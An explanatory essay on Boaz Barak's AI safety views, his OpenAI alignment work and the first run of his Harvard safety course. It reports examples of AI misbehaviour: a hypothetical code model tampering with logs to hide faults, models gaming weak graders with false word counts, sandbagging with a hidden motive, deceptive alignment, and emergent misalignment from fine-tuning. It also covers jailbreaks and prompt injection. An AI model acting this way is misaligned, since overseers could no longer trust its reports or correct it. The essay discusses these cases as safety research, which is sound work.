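# Boaz Barak's aims for Harvard's AI safety course and his dual role at Harvard and OpenAI

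## Barak's path to AI safety and his two jobs, 2022 to 2025

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, created CS 2881R, a Harvard graduate course on AI safety and alignment, and first taught it in fall 2025. On the course website, *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) announced a mix of technical material and questions about AI's effects on society. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant calls it the university's first AI safety course. Barak (2026) has posted lecture notes from a second run in fall 2026.

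Besides his job at Harvard, Barak works part time on the alignment team at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Part of his income therefore comes from a company whose products and safety methods fall within the subject he teaches. Judging the course requires knowing what he thought about AI risk before he joined OpenAI and what he has worked on there since.

Broadly, AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. In his April 2023 blog post *Thoughts on AI safety*, Barak used the term to cover self-driving car crashes, unfair automated bail decisions, job losses, misuse by hackers and the loss of human control over AI. His 2025 essays use it more narrowly. Alignment means getting an AI system to act either as the people entitled to direct it intend or in line with good values; researchers disagree about which it should be. A language model's specification is a document that sets out how the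 model should behave and whose instructions it should prioritize.

### From complexity theory to machine learning

Barak earned his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel in 2004, with a thesis on cryptography. He went on to the Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton and Microsoft Research, and left Microsoft for Harvard in early 2016, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Much of his early work was in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, and he wrote a graduate textbook on it with Sanjeev Arora. In an early sign of his later interests, he and two colleagues published a cryptographic protocol in *Nature* in 2014 that would let an inspector confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design.

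By 2019 he was publishing on how neural networks learn. One of these papers, co-written with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, showed that a larger model or more training data can make performance worse. His interest in safety began before he joined OpenAI. In 2023 he worked on copyright protection for generative models and on the limits of watermarking AI text, and spoke at an OpenAI workshop on alignment. That year he also won a National Science Foundation grant with Sitan Chen and Sham Kakade for theoretical work on the safety of generative AI.

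### Two early arguments about AI risk

His first long piece on the subject, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, appeared in November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it with Ben Edelman, a co-author of several of his machine learning papers. It addressed what they called the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems with long-term goals of their own become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they rejected the picture of a chess match between humanity and a machine.

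They pointed out that people in a real conflict would have AI tools too, so the contest that matters is between humans using AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, and an AI that plans its own strategy over years. They imagined two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and expected the all-AI company to have little advantage. Markets and politics involve so many unpredictable people that, beyond some horizon, even a brilliant planner forecasts no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. As evidence they cited Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much.

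Barak and Edelman also based an argument on how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward for success. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has an independent probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. This chance shrinks exponentially as H grows; with p at 5 percent and H at 100, it is about 0.6 percent. They concluded that developers would train powerful systems on short tasks. They argued that a system that learns to score well on short tasks will not reliably acquire a long-term goal unless that goal correlates with the score.

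Barak and Edelman concluded from this that more research effort should go into security that would stop any attacker, human or machine, and into strong systems confined to short horizons. Safety researchers were concentrating instead on giving powerful AI the right values.

The best objection in the comments on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* came from someone who agreed that short, well-scoped tasks suit AI best and put the chance of an AI takeover at only 10 to 20 percent. Barak and Edelman had assumed that AI systems would have long-term goals mainly because their makers wanted long-term planning, but the commenter described two other ways such goals could arise. In the first, a company trains an AI programmer by running its code and watching the logs and user reports. This training favors code that works, but also code that hides its faults, for instance by tampering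 with the logs. If the company discovers some of the tampering weeks later and trains against those cases, the AI may learn not to tamper, or it may equally learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever catch. Avoiding detection forever is a long-term goal, even though every task in the training was short. The second is deceptive alignment, in which an AI that happens to have a long-term goal during training performs well so that the training doesn't change the goal.

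Someone replied in the thread that companies would notice such failures and act, since a misaligned AI costs its owner money much as a dishonest employee does. That may be right, but it does not show that short training tasks produce short-term goals. Barak and Edelman had acknowledged in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, though they thought this was an easier problem than aligning an AI built to care about the distant future.

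Barak returned to the subject in April 2023 with a three-hour lecture on safety in his Harvard course on deep learning. The resulting post, *Thoughts on AI safety*, addressed a worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings steer a language model. Some researchers feared that this stage could make a model act like a genie that grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. For a model from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, Barak counted about 10^11 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main training and only about 10^5 human annotations in the feedback stage. He argued that if intelligence comes from scale, nearly all of it comes from the main training, which produces an imitation of the writing of all humanity, with no single agent behind it. People could build many agents on such an "intelligence engine", and some would be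 hostile, but their opponents would have the same engine.

The rest of his argument concerned verification and drew on his old field, complexity theory. Complexity theorists generally believe that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and mathematicians of ordinary talent referee the papers of great ones. Barak took a rule from the computer scientist Zico Kolter for when an unreliable model is still worth using. Let G be the time a person needs to do a task alone, V the time needed to check the model's answer, and p the probability that the answer is right. Someone who checks the answer first, and does the work only if it fails, spends V + (1 − p)G on average. That is less than G whenever V < pG. For a ten-hour task and a model that is right 30 percent of the time, checking first saves time on average if it takes under three hours. But Barak conceded that a large gap remained, because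 nobody had a way of checking AI output that could reliably drive the error rate to zero with more effort, and safety against a deliberate adversary may require that. He did not repost the piece on LessWrong, the forum where the 2022 essay had drawn 97 comments, and it has no comments on his blog.

The argument from scale has held up less well than the argument from checking. In 2022 and 2023, Barak treated reinforcement learning as a minor ingredient of the strongest language models. By January 2026, Barak, Wu and colleagues were proposing in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* to build a safety method into all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning, because models sometimes learn to cheat their graders during that training. The commenter's story about the AI programmer began with this kind of cheating.

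### Two employers

Barak joined OpenAI in January 2024 as a member of technical staff. His April 2025 CV still lists his Harvard professorship as his main position and puts OpenAI under "Extended visits", along with a visiting professorship at the Weizmann Institute and a summer at IBM as a student. It lists no Harvard course after fall 2023. This is consistent with a leave of absence, though Barak does not use that phrase in the CV or state his terms.

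Barak announced on his home page that from fall 2025 he would be part time at Harvard, as a Catalyst Professor, and part time at OpenAI. His LessWrong profile places him on the company's alignment team. Harvard's provost created the Catalyst title in 2024 for senior professors who want to work in industry while they continue teaching, according to Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026). The other two holders also have company posts, Doug Melton at Vertex Pharmaceuticals and Michael Brenner at Google Research. Barak told the Gazette that he values the position particularly for what it lets him bring to teaching AI safety.

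In 2019, Barak told The Harvard Crimson for its article *Bridging Industry and Academia* that his years at Microsoft Research had broadened him as a scholar and teacher, and had put him among social scientists he would not have met in a university department. He had left Microsoft by the time he taught at Harvard, but he holds his Harvard and OpenAI jobs at the same time.

### The work at OpenAI

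Barak co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) with 14 others. The paper introduced a method for training reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used the method on its o-series models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) recounts the observation behind it, that a strong reasoning model gives safer answers when the prompt includes the relevant safety policy. Putting every policy into every prompt would make prompts very long, so the developers train the model to recall the policies by itself.

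The developers begin with safety specifications that people have written in plain language. A reasoning model produces examples, each containing a prompt, a chain of thought about the policy, and a final answer, so no person has to write the reasoning or the answers. The developers fine-tune a model on these examples, then train it with reinforcement learning, in which a second model acts as judge. According to BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment*, the judge scores each response against the specification, and this score serves as the reward in place of the human ratings used in the older method. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the trained model considers a user's request, identifies the policy text that applies, and drafts its answer accordingly.

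OpenAI's researchers reported that the trained models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules) better than before and also refused fewer harmless requests. A developer can easily improve one of these at the expense of the other, so improving both is a real achievement. But outsiders could not simply repeat the work. *STAR-1* (2025) noted that earlier studies had supplied neither concrete policies nor datasets, and its researchers had to write their own policies for eight categories of harm.

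The policies in that work were internal to OpenAI. The company also publishes a specification, the Model Spec, for users, developers and its own staff. It describes how OpenAI's models should behave and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. People outside the company can compare a model's behavior with the specification, but publishing it does not ensure that the model complies or reveal when it fails to.

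Confessions address that last problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, published in December 2025, describes the method as a proof of concept. After a model answers, a developer asks it for a separate report. The report lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. During training, another model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. So a model that cheats on a programming test and then reports the cheating keeps the reward for the test and earns another for the report.

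Barak and colleagues use a small calculation to explain why a model that has learned to fool one grader can still learn to be honest with the other. On a hard programming task, suppose an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling them. Training then favors the trick. In the confession, a lie might again fool the grader half the time, but the truth is easy to tell and prove, because the model can show how the trick worked. Training therefore favors honesty as long as an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time. This applies the 2023 argument about verification, that confirming one fault someone has pointed out takes less work than searching a whole answer for faults.

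OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior. Averaged across the evaluations, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4 percent. That is a share of all responses, so the share of breaches that went unconfessed must be higher, unless the model broke its instructions every time.

Another experiment tested the theory more directly by asking the model for letters whose sentences had prescribed word counts. The researchers used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at grading the letters. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model confessed in nearly 100 percent of the cases where it had failed.

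In January 2026, Barak and colleagues described a newer training run that improved results on most evaluations but apparently worsened them on one. In that evaluation, which tested for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), the model was told that a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, the model acknowledged its wrong answers but left out the motive. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, though the motive is what an overseer would most want to know. They also accept that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out what nobody thought to ask.

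In *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong commenter agreed that honesty is probably easier for today's models but doubted that this would last. A far more capable AI could report that all is well, or admit to something trivial, and checking that report would be as hard as checking the original work. The calculation above depends on the truth being easier to verify than the lie, which is much clearer for a confession of guilt than for a claim of innocence. The 4.4 percent figure cannot resolve this doubt, because it comes from tests in which the researchers already knew what misbehavior to look for.

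## The essays that framed the course: AI safety as an engineering problem

In January 2025, a year after he joined OpenAI, Barak published *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* on his blog. He also posted it on LessWrong, where it drew 55 comments. By AI safety he now meant technical means of preventing large-scale harm from deployed AI, and he left out dangers such as mass surveillance, which technical means alone cannot prevent. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks, within two to four years, and he expected it to be largely a scaled-up version of existing models. If so, researchers can build safety methods now, test them on current models and measure whether they improve, as engineers do to make other technologies safe. He doubted that a method showing no sign of working on today's models would work on later ones.

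### Why safety will not take care of itself

Barak saw some truth in the argument that the market will deliver safe AI, but he thought that markets, institutions and safety research would all move more slowly than AI. The argument is that companies need AI to be reliable as they use it for more important work, so they will pay for safety as they pay for any other improvement.

Barak compared AI safety to commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Everyone involved had strong reasons to make flying safer, yet deaths per trillion passenger-kilometers took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. At that pace, the death rate would fall by only about 30 percent in four years, the long end of Barak's AGI forecast.

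Barak gave two reasons why AI is harder to make safe than aviation. The first is that AI is developing much faster. He compared going from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to AGI with going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. The second is that AI safety is harder to measure. A plane either lands safely or doesn't, but a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can misapply human intelligence, from direct physical harm to misinformation and social upheaval. This is the more serious difficulty for treating safety as engineering, because AI researchers must first decide what to count, whereas aviation engineers could count crashes.

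Barak also described safety and alignment as capabilities, and a commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* disputed the word. Researchers usually separate what a system can do if it tries from what it is inclined to do, and alignment concerns inclination. Barak replied that designing a chemical weapon with 50 percent probability is a capability, and so is obeying, with 99.999 percent probability, an instruction never to design one. The commenter answered that nearly everyone is capable of not committing armed robbery, but some people still commit it. The distinction matters because capabilities have tended to improve as developers add computing power and data. If alignment is an inclination, developers cannot assume that it will improve too.

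Barak went on to reject a popular plan to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. He expected no pause in which to carry this out, because AI improves unevenly and several companies and countries are deploying it at once. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, he argued, AI will already be in use in dangerous settings.

He also thought that no single idea would solve the problem. Safety would need defense in depth, with several imperfect safeguards that each catch some of what the others miss. Developers must start building these before AGI arrives. For example, an AI that finds software flaws is of little use unless computers can already receive and verify security patches. Good practice also spreads slowly. By 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used cryptographic function, and practical attacks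 appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore wanted developers to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety.

A reader of Barak's blog rightly pointed out that an AI scientist might produce many insights, so the plan could work without a single decisive one. But the argument about timing still holds, because even many insights can arrive too late.

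Two of the six thoughts concern particular safeguards. Barak ranked detection above prevention because an attacker needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to evade detection on every query. He considered interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, useful for diagnosis but neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He suspected that these workings are messy, so any description simple enough to understand would fail too often to rely on.

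### Compliance instead of values

The essay's third thought defines what the engineers should build. Barak rejected value alignment, in which an AI's main goal is human welfare and it derives its conduct from that goal. He did not want an AI to reason from abstract principles to the conclusion that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best. Countries and companies run on long, detailed rules, with courts to settle conflicts, and he wanted AI to work similarly.

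Barak called his alternative robust reasonable compliance. The AI follows its specification precisely where it is clear, and elsewhere follows its spirit as ordinary people would understand it. "Robust" means that the AI does this even when an adversary supplies part of its input, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Barak proposed a jury of ordinary people, rather than ethicists, as the test of what is reasonable. The logician Kurt Gödel reportedly found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants an AI that is clever enough to see such a reading but too reasonable to act on it.

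He also argued that people trust doctors and lawyers partly because they keep to a code of conduct even when they think breaking it would serve the greater good. His example was a June 2020 letter in which more than 1,000 health workers supported protests against racism but not protests against stay-at-home orders. Trust in physicians fell substantially over the next four years, but that period included most of the pandemic, so the decline is weak evidence of the letter's effect.

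Barak admitted that his approach has moral drawbacks. It rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 went against protocol and treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. It also rules out an AI John Brown, the militant American abolitionist, because abolitionists were a minority in their time and a jury of typical people might have found them unreasonable. Barak still wanted AI systems to follow the rules, and humans to write them, change them and decide when to break them.

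Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, preferred "lovingly reasonable robust compliance", which adds a bias toward human welfare. A commenter sided with Zaremba, arguing that Barak had shown at most that AI systems can do without care for humans. Such care may still help, the commenter wrote, because people struggle to put their most important wishes into words. An AI can easily understand a request to make someone money, but a meaningful life is much harder to specify. The commenter also cited an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, in which a model trained on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity became about as harmless as models trained on many specific principles.

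Barak replied that he does want models to care about humans but disagrees about the order of priority. A judge may turn to moral principles when the law is silent or ambiguous, but may not overrule a clear law. He would deny AI the right to civil disobedience that people sometimes claim. His reply does not address the experiment, since a model that learns well from one general principle may need fewer detailed rules than Barak supposed.

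Another commenter asked what happens when every reasonable reading of the specification requires something bad. Barak conceded that there is no easy solution, but hoped that AI systems would interpret rules as the more reasonable judges do, more creatively as the literal result becomes more extreme. The same commenter warned that relying on compliance means trusting the people who write the specification instead of the AI, and that those people could make the AI loyal to themselves. If there were one leading AI project, the commenter argued, this could end in dictatorship. Barak agreed that control over computing power would be crucial, and hoped that it would rest with bodies at least somewhat accountable to the public.

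Seth Herd, who has written on LessWrong in favor of AI that follows instructions, gave a different reason for putting compliance first. Herd argued that the first AGI might interpret its intended values in ways people never expected, so it is safer to build one that accepts correction and leave values for later. Herd added that leaving humans in charge of such a system, even briefly, "sounds pretty scary too".

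### Relative power and the hostile superintelligence

Barak's sixth thought is that humanity could survive even if someone wrote a specification telling an AI to do as much harm as possible, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Similarly, a superintelligence intent on destruction would doom humanity if it were the only one, but could be outmatched if it were one of many. Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, and compares how much of that power attackers and defenders control.

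As an invented example, suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, of which attackers hold 5, defenders hold 35, and businesses use the other 60 for profit. If better AI makes every unit a thousand times as effective, the defenders remain seven times as strong as the attackers. Suppose also that it takes k units of defense to cancel one unit of attack. The defenders hold out if 35 is greater than 5k, so k must be below 7. If k is 10 for some new weapon, they lose despite their large lead. If k is 100, they need 500 units, five times as many as exist.

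The conclusion therefore depends on k staying below the defenders' lead for every dangerous technology. Barak acknowledged that the safe ratio could change but stressed that the attacker's advantage is not infinite. A finite k could still exceed the defenders' lead, however. Barak also expected the difficulty of an attack to rise faster than its death toll, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

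The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested this with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and that natural immune systems might not work against. Greenblatt thought that about 50 experts could in principle build them and probably kill most of humanity. Barak answered that 5,000 experts working on defense against those 50 would have a good chance, which implies that k is probably below 100. The reply in the thread was that k could be well over 100, because defenders have no clear way to save most of the world's plants. Barak said that he was no biology expert and was not sure that intelligence is what limits either side. Greenblatt agreed with a weaker conclusion, that humanity could potentially win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans.

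Another commenter argued that superintelligent AI might compress a century of technology into five years, and that defenders would have to cope with every lethal invention in time. The risks compound, as the dead ends did in Barak and Edelman's 2022 argument about long tasks. To use invented numbers again, if each of 20 inventions carried an independent 5 percent risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 36 percent. Barak replied that the commenter seemed to assume an infinite advantage for attackers. He added that he was not promising safety, and that the good side would need the kind of lead the United States has over North Korea, not the kind it has over Russia. The commenter denied assuming an infinite advantage and pointed out that stopping an asteroid takes finite resources, but nobody could have done it in 1825.

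Barak's argument also depends on the defenders' AI systems being on their side. One commenter noted that AI systems are much more alike than people are, because developers can copy them, so they may all share the same flaw. In the invented example, if the defenders' 35 units all run one model and that model is misaligned, the attackers have 40 units and the defenders have none. The argument in the sixth thought therefore does not hold if alignment fails everywhere at once.

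### Can alignment be solved?

Barak took up this question in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (June 2025). He wrote that he believed "it is possible to solve" the technical alignment problem, but that he would not defend the claim there. Under his description of a solution, an AI of any level of intelligence would do its best to follow the words and intent of its instructions, and people could examine it and get a faithful account of its reasoning, actions and observations. Following instructions is the compliance discussed in the January essay. The honesty requirement is new, and it became the aim of the confessions work at OpenAI later that year.

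Barak takes his meaning of "solve" from cryptography, which offers no perfect guarantee but lets the user of a cipher make an attacker's chance of success as small as desired by choosing a longer key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so someone guessing a 128-bit key faces 2^128 possibilities, while encryption still takes little computation. Barak called this exponential relationship extremely lucky. If the attacker's work grew only with the square of the defender's, the same protection would require about 2^64 steps from the defender, or 18 billion billion. Nobody knows which kind of relationship holds between an AI's reliability and the resources developers spend on it. Experiments are needed to find out, and the answer determines whether very high reliability is practical.

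Barak's statements in 2025 support the view that researchers can make progress on alignment through measurement and engineering, but they do not show that researchers will solve it. In January he wrote "We don't know how to do this today" about compliance at any desired level of reliability, and he made the same point about robustness against attack. In June he added that even a solvable problem may not be solved in time. He feared total failure less than an "uncanny valley" of partial success, in which developers could align AI well enough to deploy it widely but discover the harmful exceptions too late.

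A commenter on *Machines of Faithful Obedience* observed that even people who see a greater than 25 percent chance of an AI takeover would call alignment solvable, so that belief hardly makes someone an optimist. Those people doubt that anyone will solve it with the time and money available. Barak said that he was probably more optimistic than they were, but would not say that alignment will be solved "by default". He pointed to Microsoft, which made security its top priority only after huge scandals, and hoped that AI companies would not wait for similar failures.

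Barak and the commenter disagree more deeply about how superhuman AI will come about. Barak argued that developers cannot build it until they learn to train AI on tasks too hard for humans to supervise, and that obedience and honesty are tasks of this kind. The commenter replied that an AI might become superhuman by carrying over skills from easier tasks, or by learning from flawed feedback. Developers would then have no assurance that the AI would obey them, even though it could. Barak conceded that the essay did not justify his optimism and said he hoped to justify it through empirical progress instead of discussion. But an AI that follows its specification in tests and departs from it when unobserved would make that progress look better than it is. Barak regards such faking as closely related to robustness, but it is a harder problem than an ordinary defect in an aircraft part, which does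 not behave differently during inspections.

Most of the June essay is about dangers that a technical solution would not remove. Companies might keep their best models to themselves and use them to train successors, so public use would not expose the models' errors. Governments might race to build weapons. Barak also returns to the drawback he accepted in January and lists "overly obedient AI" among the risks. Disobedient officials such as Petrov and the whistleblower Edward Snowden have protected the public, and no government will choose to deploy an AI like them. His remedies include human decision-makers in high-stakes settings and a specification for government AI that puts the constitution and other laws first.

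### What Barak kept and changed in 2026

In July 2026 Barak published *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, which imagines that the transition to AGI has gone badly and looks for the causes. He wrote that alignment remains unsolved and that current models can be dishonest, disobey instructions and cheat on tasks. But he described their misalignment as "bounded". A model told to do X may follow the letter of the instruction but not its intent, or break common-sense limits to finish the task, but it does not pretend to do X while pursuing an unrelated goal. As long as this holds, developers can use AI systems to check one another.

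Barak argued that capable models need not scheme, citing as evidence an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages. This shows that a model can carry out a long plan, but it doesn't rule out hidden aims, and Barak noted that testing for scheming will become harder as models grow more aware of their situation. In a footnote, he said he was not justifying the claim that bounded misalignment is the main kind in current models, or guaranteeing that this will remain true.

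Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI helps to build its successors, because staying exactly level would take an unlikely balance. Small differences between generations compound. As a made-up example, if each generation had 10 percent more misalignment than the last, it would grow almost sevenfold over 20 generations; if each had 10 percent less, about an eighth would remain. Barak was optimistic that developers can make it shrink, and called this "a matter of execution and investment rather than new discoveries", though he added that it "remains to be seen".

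That is his most confident statement on how tractable safety is, and it goes further than the 2025 essays. He had already denied that one brilliant idea would solve safety, but he had also called reliable compliance a research problem that nobody knew how to solve. The July essay does not name a result that has since solved it.

He became more cautious about relative power. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, where it can fix bugs and install patches cheaply. He was less sure of the balance for biological weapons, where Greenblatt had pressed him. He now treats a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions as a way to buy time for stronger defenses, such as early detection of viruses and screening of DNA orders. If AGI does turn out badly, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of job losses, smaller accidents, distrust and international rivalry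 rather than a single attack or takeover.

Barak still preferred compliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, has a section on refusing to help small groups seize power. Barak called the section thoughtful and shared its intention, but thought that relying on a model's character for this was "doomed to fail". A model working in a classified facility cannot read the news or talk to a neighbor, so it may not know that its task is part of a power grab. He also considered it undemocratic for companies to design an AI that could decide to leak secrets as Snowden did. He wanted courts, legislators, the press and citizens to have strong AI of their own so that they could oversee the government. He wrote that AI should have the good character of a helpful neighbor, not that of a Gandhi or a Churchill.

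Later that summer Barak wrote in a LessWrong comment that he was not an "intent alignment absolutist", where intent includes that of the company that sets a model's policies as well as the user's. He said value alignment is important too, because no set of instructions can cover every case and a model needs good values to interpret its policies and handle unforeseen situations. This is less of a change from the January 2025 heading "Alignment is not about loving humanity" than it may seem, because he had already said that values should guide a model where its specification is unclear or doesn't cover a case, and he still gives clear instructions priority over values.

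## What the course was meant to teach, and how the first run went

On July 3, 2025, two months before the first lecture, Barak asked LessWrong readers what an AI safety course should contain. In *Call for suggestions*, he wrote that he wanted to cover the ways AI could go wrong, and listed malfunction, misuse, social upheaval, arms races, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control. This was a wider range than in his January essay, which had set surveillance aside. He also wanted students to learn from software security, aviation, car and drug safety, and nuclear arms control, and to study company policies, regulation, forecasts and how people make them.

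Barak admitted that these wishes conflicted somewhat. He gets "antsy" without math and code, so he intended 80 percent of the course to be technical, with research papers and hands-on projects. The technical topics were evaluations, attacks, mitigations, interpretability and model organisms (models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it). He also hoped to learn something himself by teaching recent results that he would not otherwise find time to work through.

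### Suggestions that pulled another way

One commenter wanted Barak to teach the barriers to safe AI, drawing an analogy to complexity theory, Barak's own field. Complexity theorists have shown that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle P versus NP, the question of whether checking a solution is easier than finding one. The commenter thought alignment has similar but less crisp barriers. For example, if people get only one attempt at a safe superhuman AI, no method that requires observing one beforehand can work. This matters for Barak's approach, which relies on lessons from today's models carrying over to later ones.

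Another commenter asked for the "hard part" of value alignment, meaning how to give a model the intended values and be certain they will hold as it grows. Someone replied that complexity theorists know direct attempts at P versus NP fail, so they usually work on smaller related problems, and that alignment researchers may have to do the same.

A third suggestion was agent foundations, a branch of theory about idealized agents, and in particular how an agent can trust a smarter one whose actions it cannot predict. Barak answered that this was close to his background in interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and catches false claims with high probability. He still planned to keep the course "very empirical". The commenter objected that every rigorous empirical science uses theory, and that Barak had not taught cryptography by experiment alone, though it too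 deals with adversaries. The objection was fair, because a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought to test.

A commenter who worked at the safety organization Redwood Research, and acknowledged that bias, wanted a reasonably large part of the course to cover scheming, where an AI only pretends to be aligned. Barak replied that he wanted to discuss the more general question of whether models can tell training, testing and deployment apart and behave differently in each. The course covered scheming in one of its 13 weeks, along with deception and reward hacking (cheating the grader).

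### Measurement and scale

Barak introduced the course to applicants on July 20 in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, a post on his blog, Windows on Theory. He began with the disagreement among forecasters, who have predicted everything from utopia to catastrophe. He warned that even people who expect fast progress can underestimate it. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given AI less than an 8 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

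A plot in the introduction placed possible futures by economic output and life expectancy. The numbers came from OpenAI's o3 model, which Barak had asked to interpret the forecasters' scenarios, and he labeled them as illustrative. They shouldn't be relied on much. The catastrophe scenario, for example, combines up to 7 billion deaths with a fall in output of only 30 percent. Output grows by 55 percent over the decade in the utopia and by 79 percent under a "technofeudal oligarchy", where a tiny elite owns nearly everything, so anyone who judged the future by output alone would prefer the oligarchy.

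That difficulty falls under measurement, the first of the course's two themes. Barak wrote that AI researchers have repeatedly found that once they can measure an objective, they can improve it. In January he had described difficulties in measuring safety, and he later added that safety may depend on a model's worst behavior instead of its average behavior, on how several AI systems and people interact, or on something as hard to define as cheating.

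The other theme was scale. Developers keep giving AI systems more data and computing power, and people keep finding new uses for them. Barak therefore wanted students to ask whether scale makes each danger better or worse and each safeguard more or less effective. For example, a filter that catches clumsy attacks from a weak model may be useless against a strong one, but having a model reason about its rules may work better as its reasoning improves.

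Barak left one question open that he had already answered for himself, whether alignment should mean following instructions, having good values or something else.

### Homework zero

Barak capped the class size, and students from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to compete for places. Applicants had to replicate a variant of an experiment on emergent misalignment by August 4, using code from the course staff. Barak offered each applicant up to $40 for computing costs.

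Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first lecture, summarize the research behind the assignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code. The models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with other harmful material, including risky financial advice, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).

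Turner and colleagues also showed how small a change is enough. They used low-rank adapters, which add a simple correction to a model's weights while leaving the originals unchanged. In the simplest case, rank 1, the correction to a table of weights with m rows and n columns is a column of m numbers multiplied by a row of n numbers. The developer adjusts only m + n numbers instead of m × n, or 2,000 instead of a million for a table of 1,000 by 1,000. The small models and corrections kept the computation low enough for a summer assignment.

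People have long had a vague worry that an AI trained for one purpose may turn out bad in ways its makers did not foresee. The experiment makes this measurable. A researcher fine-tunes a model on narrow data, asks it questions on unrelated subjects, and has a second model score each answer for alignment and coherence. Comparing these scores with the original model's shows how far the damage has spread. The coherence score is needed to distinguish malicious answers from the nonsense a model may produce if training breaks it.

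At the first lecture, a student, Valerio Pepe, asked whether good behavior also spreads. Pepe expanded 50 bioethics questions to 6,000 by varying them. Pepe then had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, answer them under instructions to apply four principles of bioethics, and fine-tuned the model on its answers with the instructions removed. Its alignment score on environmental policy questions rose from 77.6 to 82.4.

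A second experiment by Pepe makes that result harder to interpret. Pepe trained the model on its own answers to 6,000 ordinary prompts with no particular ethical content. Its alignment score rose from 76.6 to 87.9, and its coherence score from 86.7 to 92.3. The two experiments used different judges and questions, so the gains are not directly comparable. But the bioethics answers were also the model's own, so some or all of the first gain may have come from that rather than from the ethics. When Pepe used answers by other models and by people instead, alignment barely changed and coherence dropped to 75.4. Chooi and colleagues called the second result surprising and suggested that the small model had been undertrained to begin with. The work was a good opening for a course about measurement because a clear difference between two scores had at least two possible explanations.

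### From the essays to the syllabus

Chooi, who helps run Harvard's AI safety student group, enrolled partly for Barak's "refreshing takes" and named both *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* and *Machines of Faithful Obedience*. Chooi also hoped to hear about dangers they might have overlooked. Siwek wanted a more academic grounding in the subject, and Wang wanted to work out what safety means.

The syllabus Barak posted matches the essays most closely in its first half. The third week was on security, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), protecting model weights, and defense in depth. In the fourth week, students discussed specifications and wrote their own. The seventh week was on the relationship between capabilities and safety, which Barak had argued about with a commenter in January.

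Other weeks covered ideas that Barak rates less highly or disputes. The first week's reading paired an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread slowly, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superhuman level within a few years. Interpretability, which Barak had called neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, had a full session with four guest lecturers, more than any other topic. The readings on self-improvement included arguments for and against an intelligence explosion.

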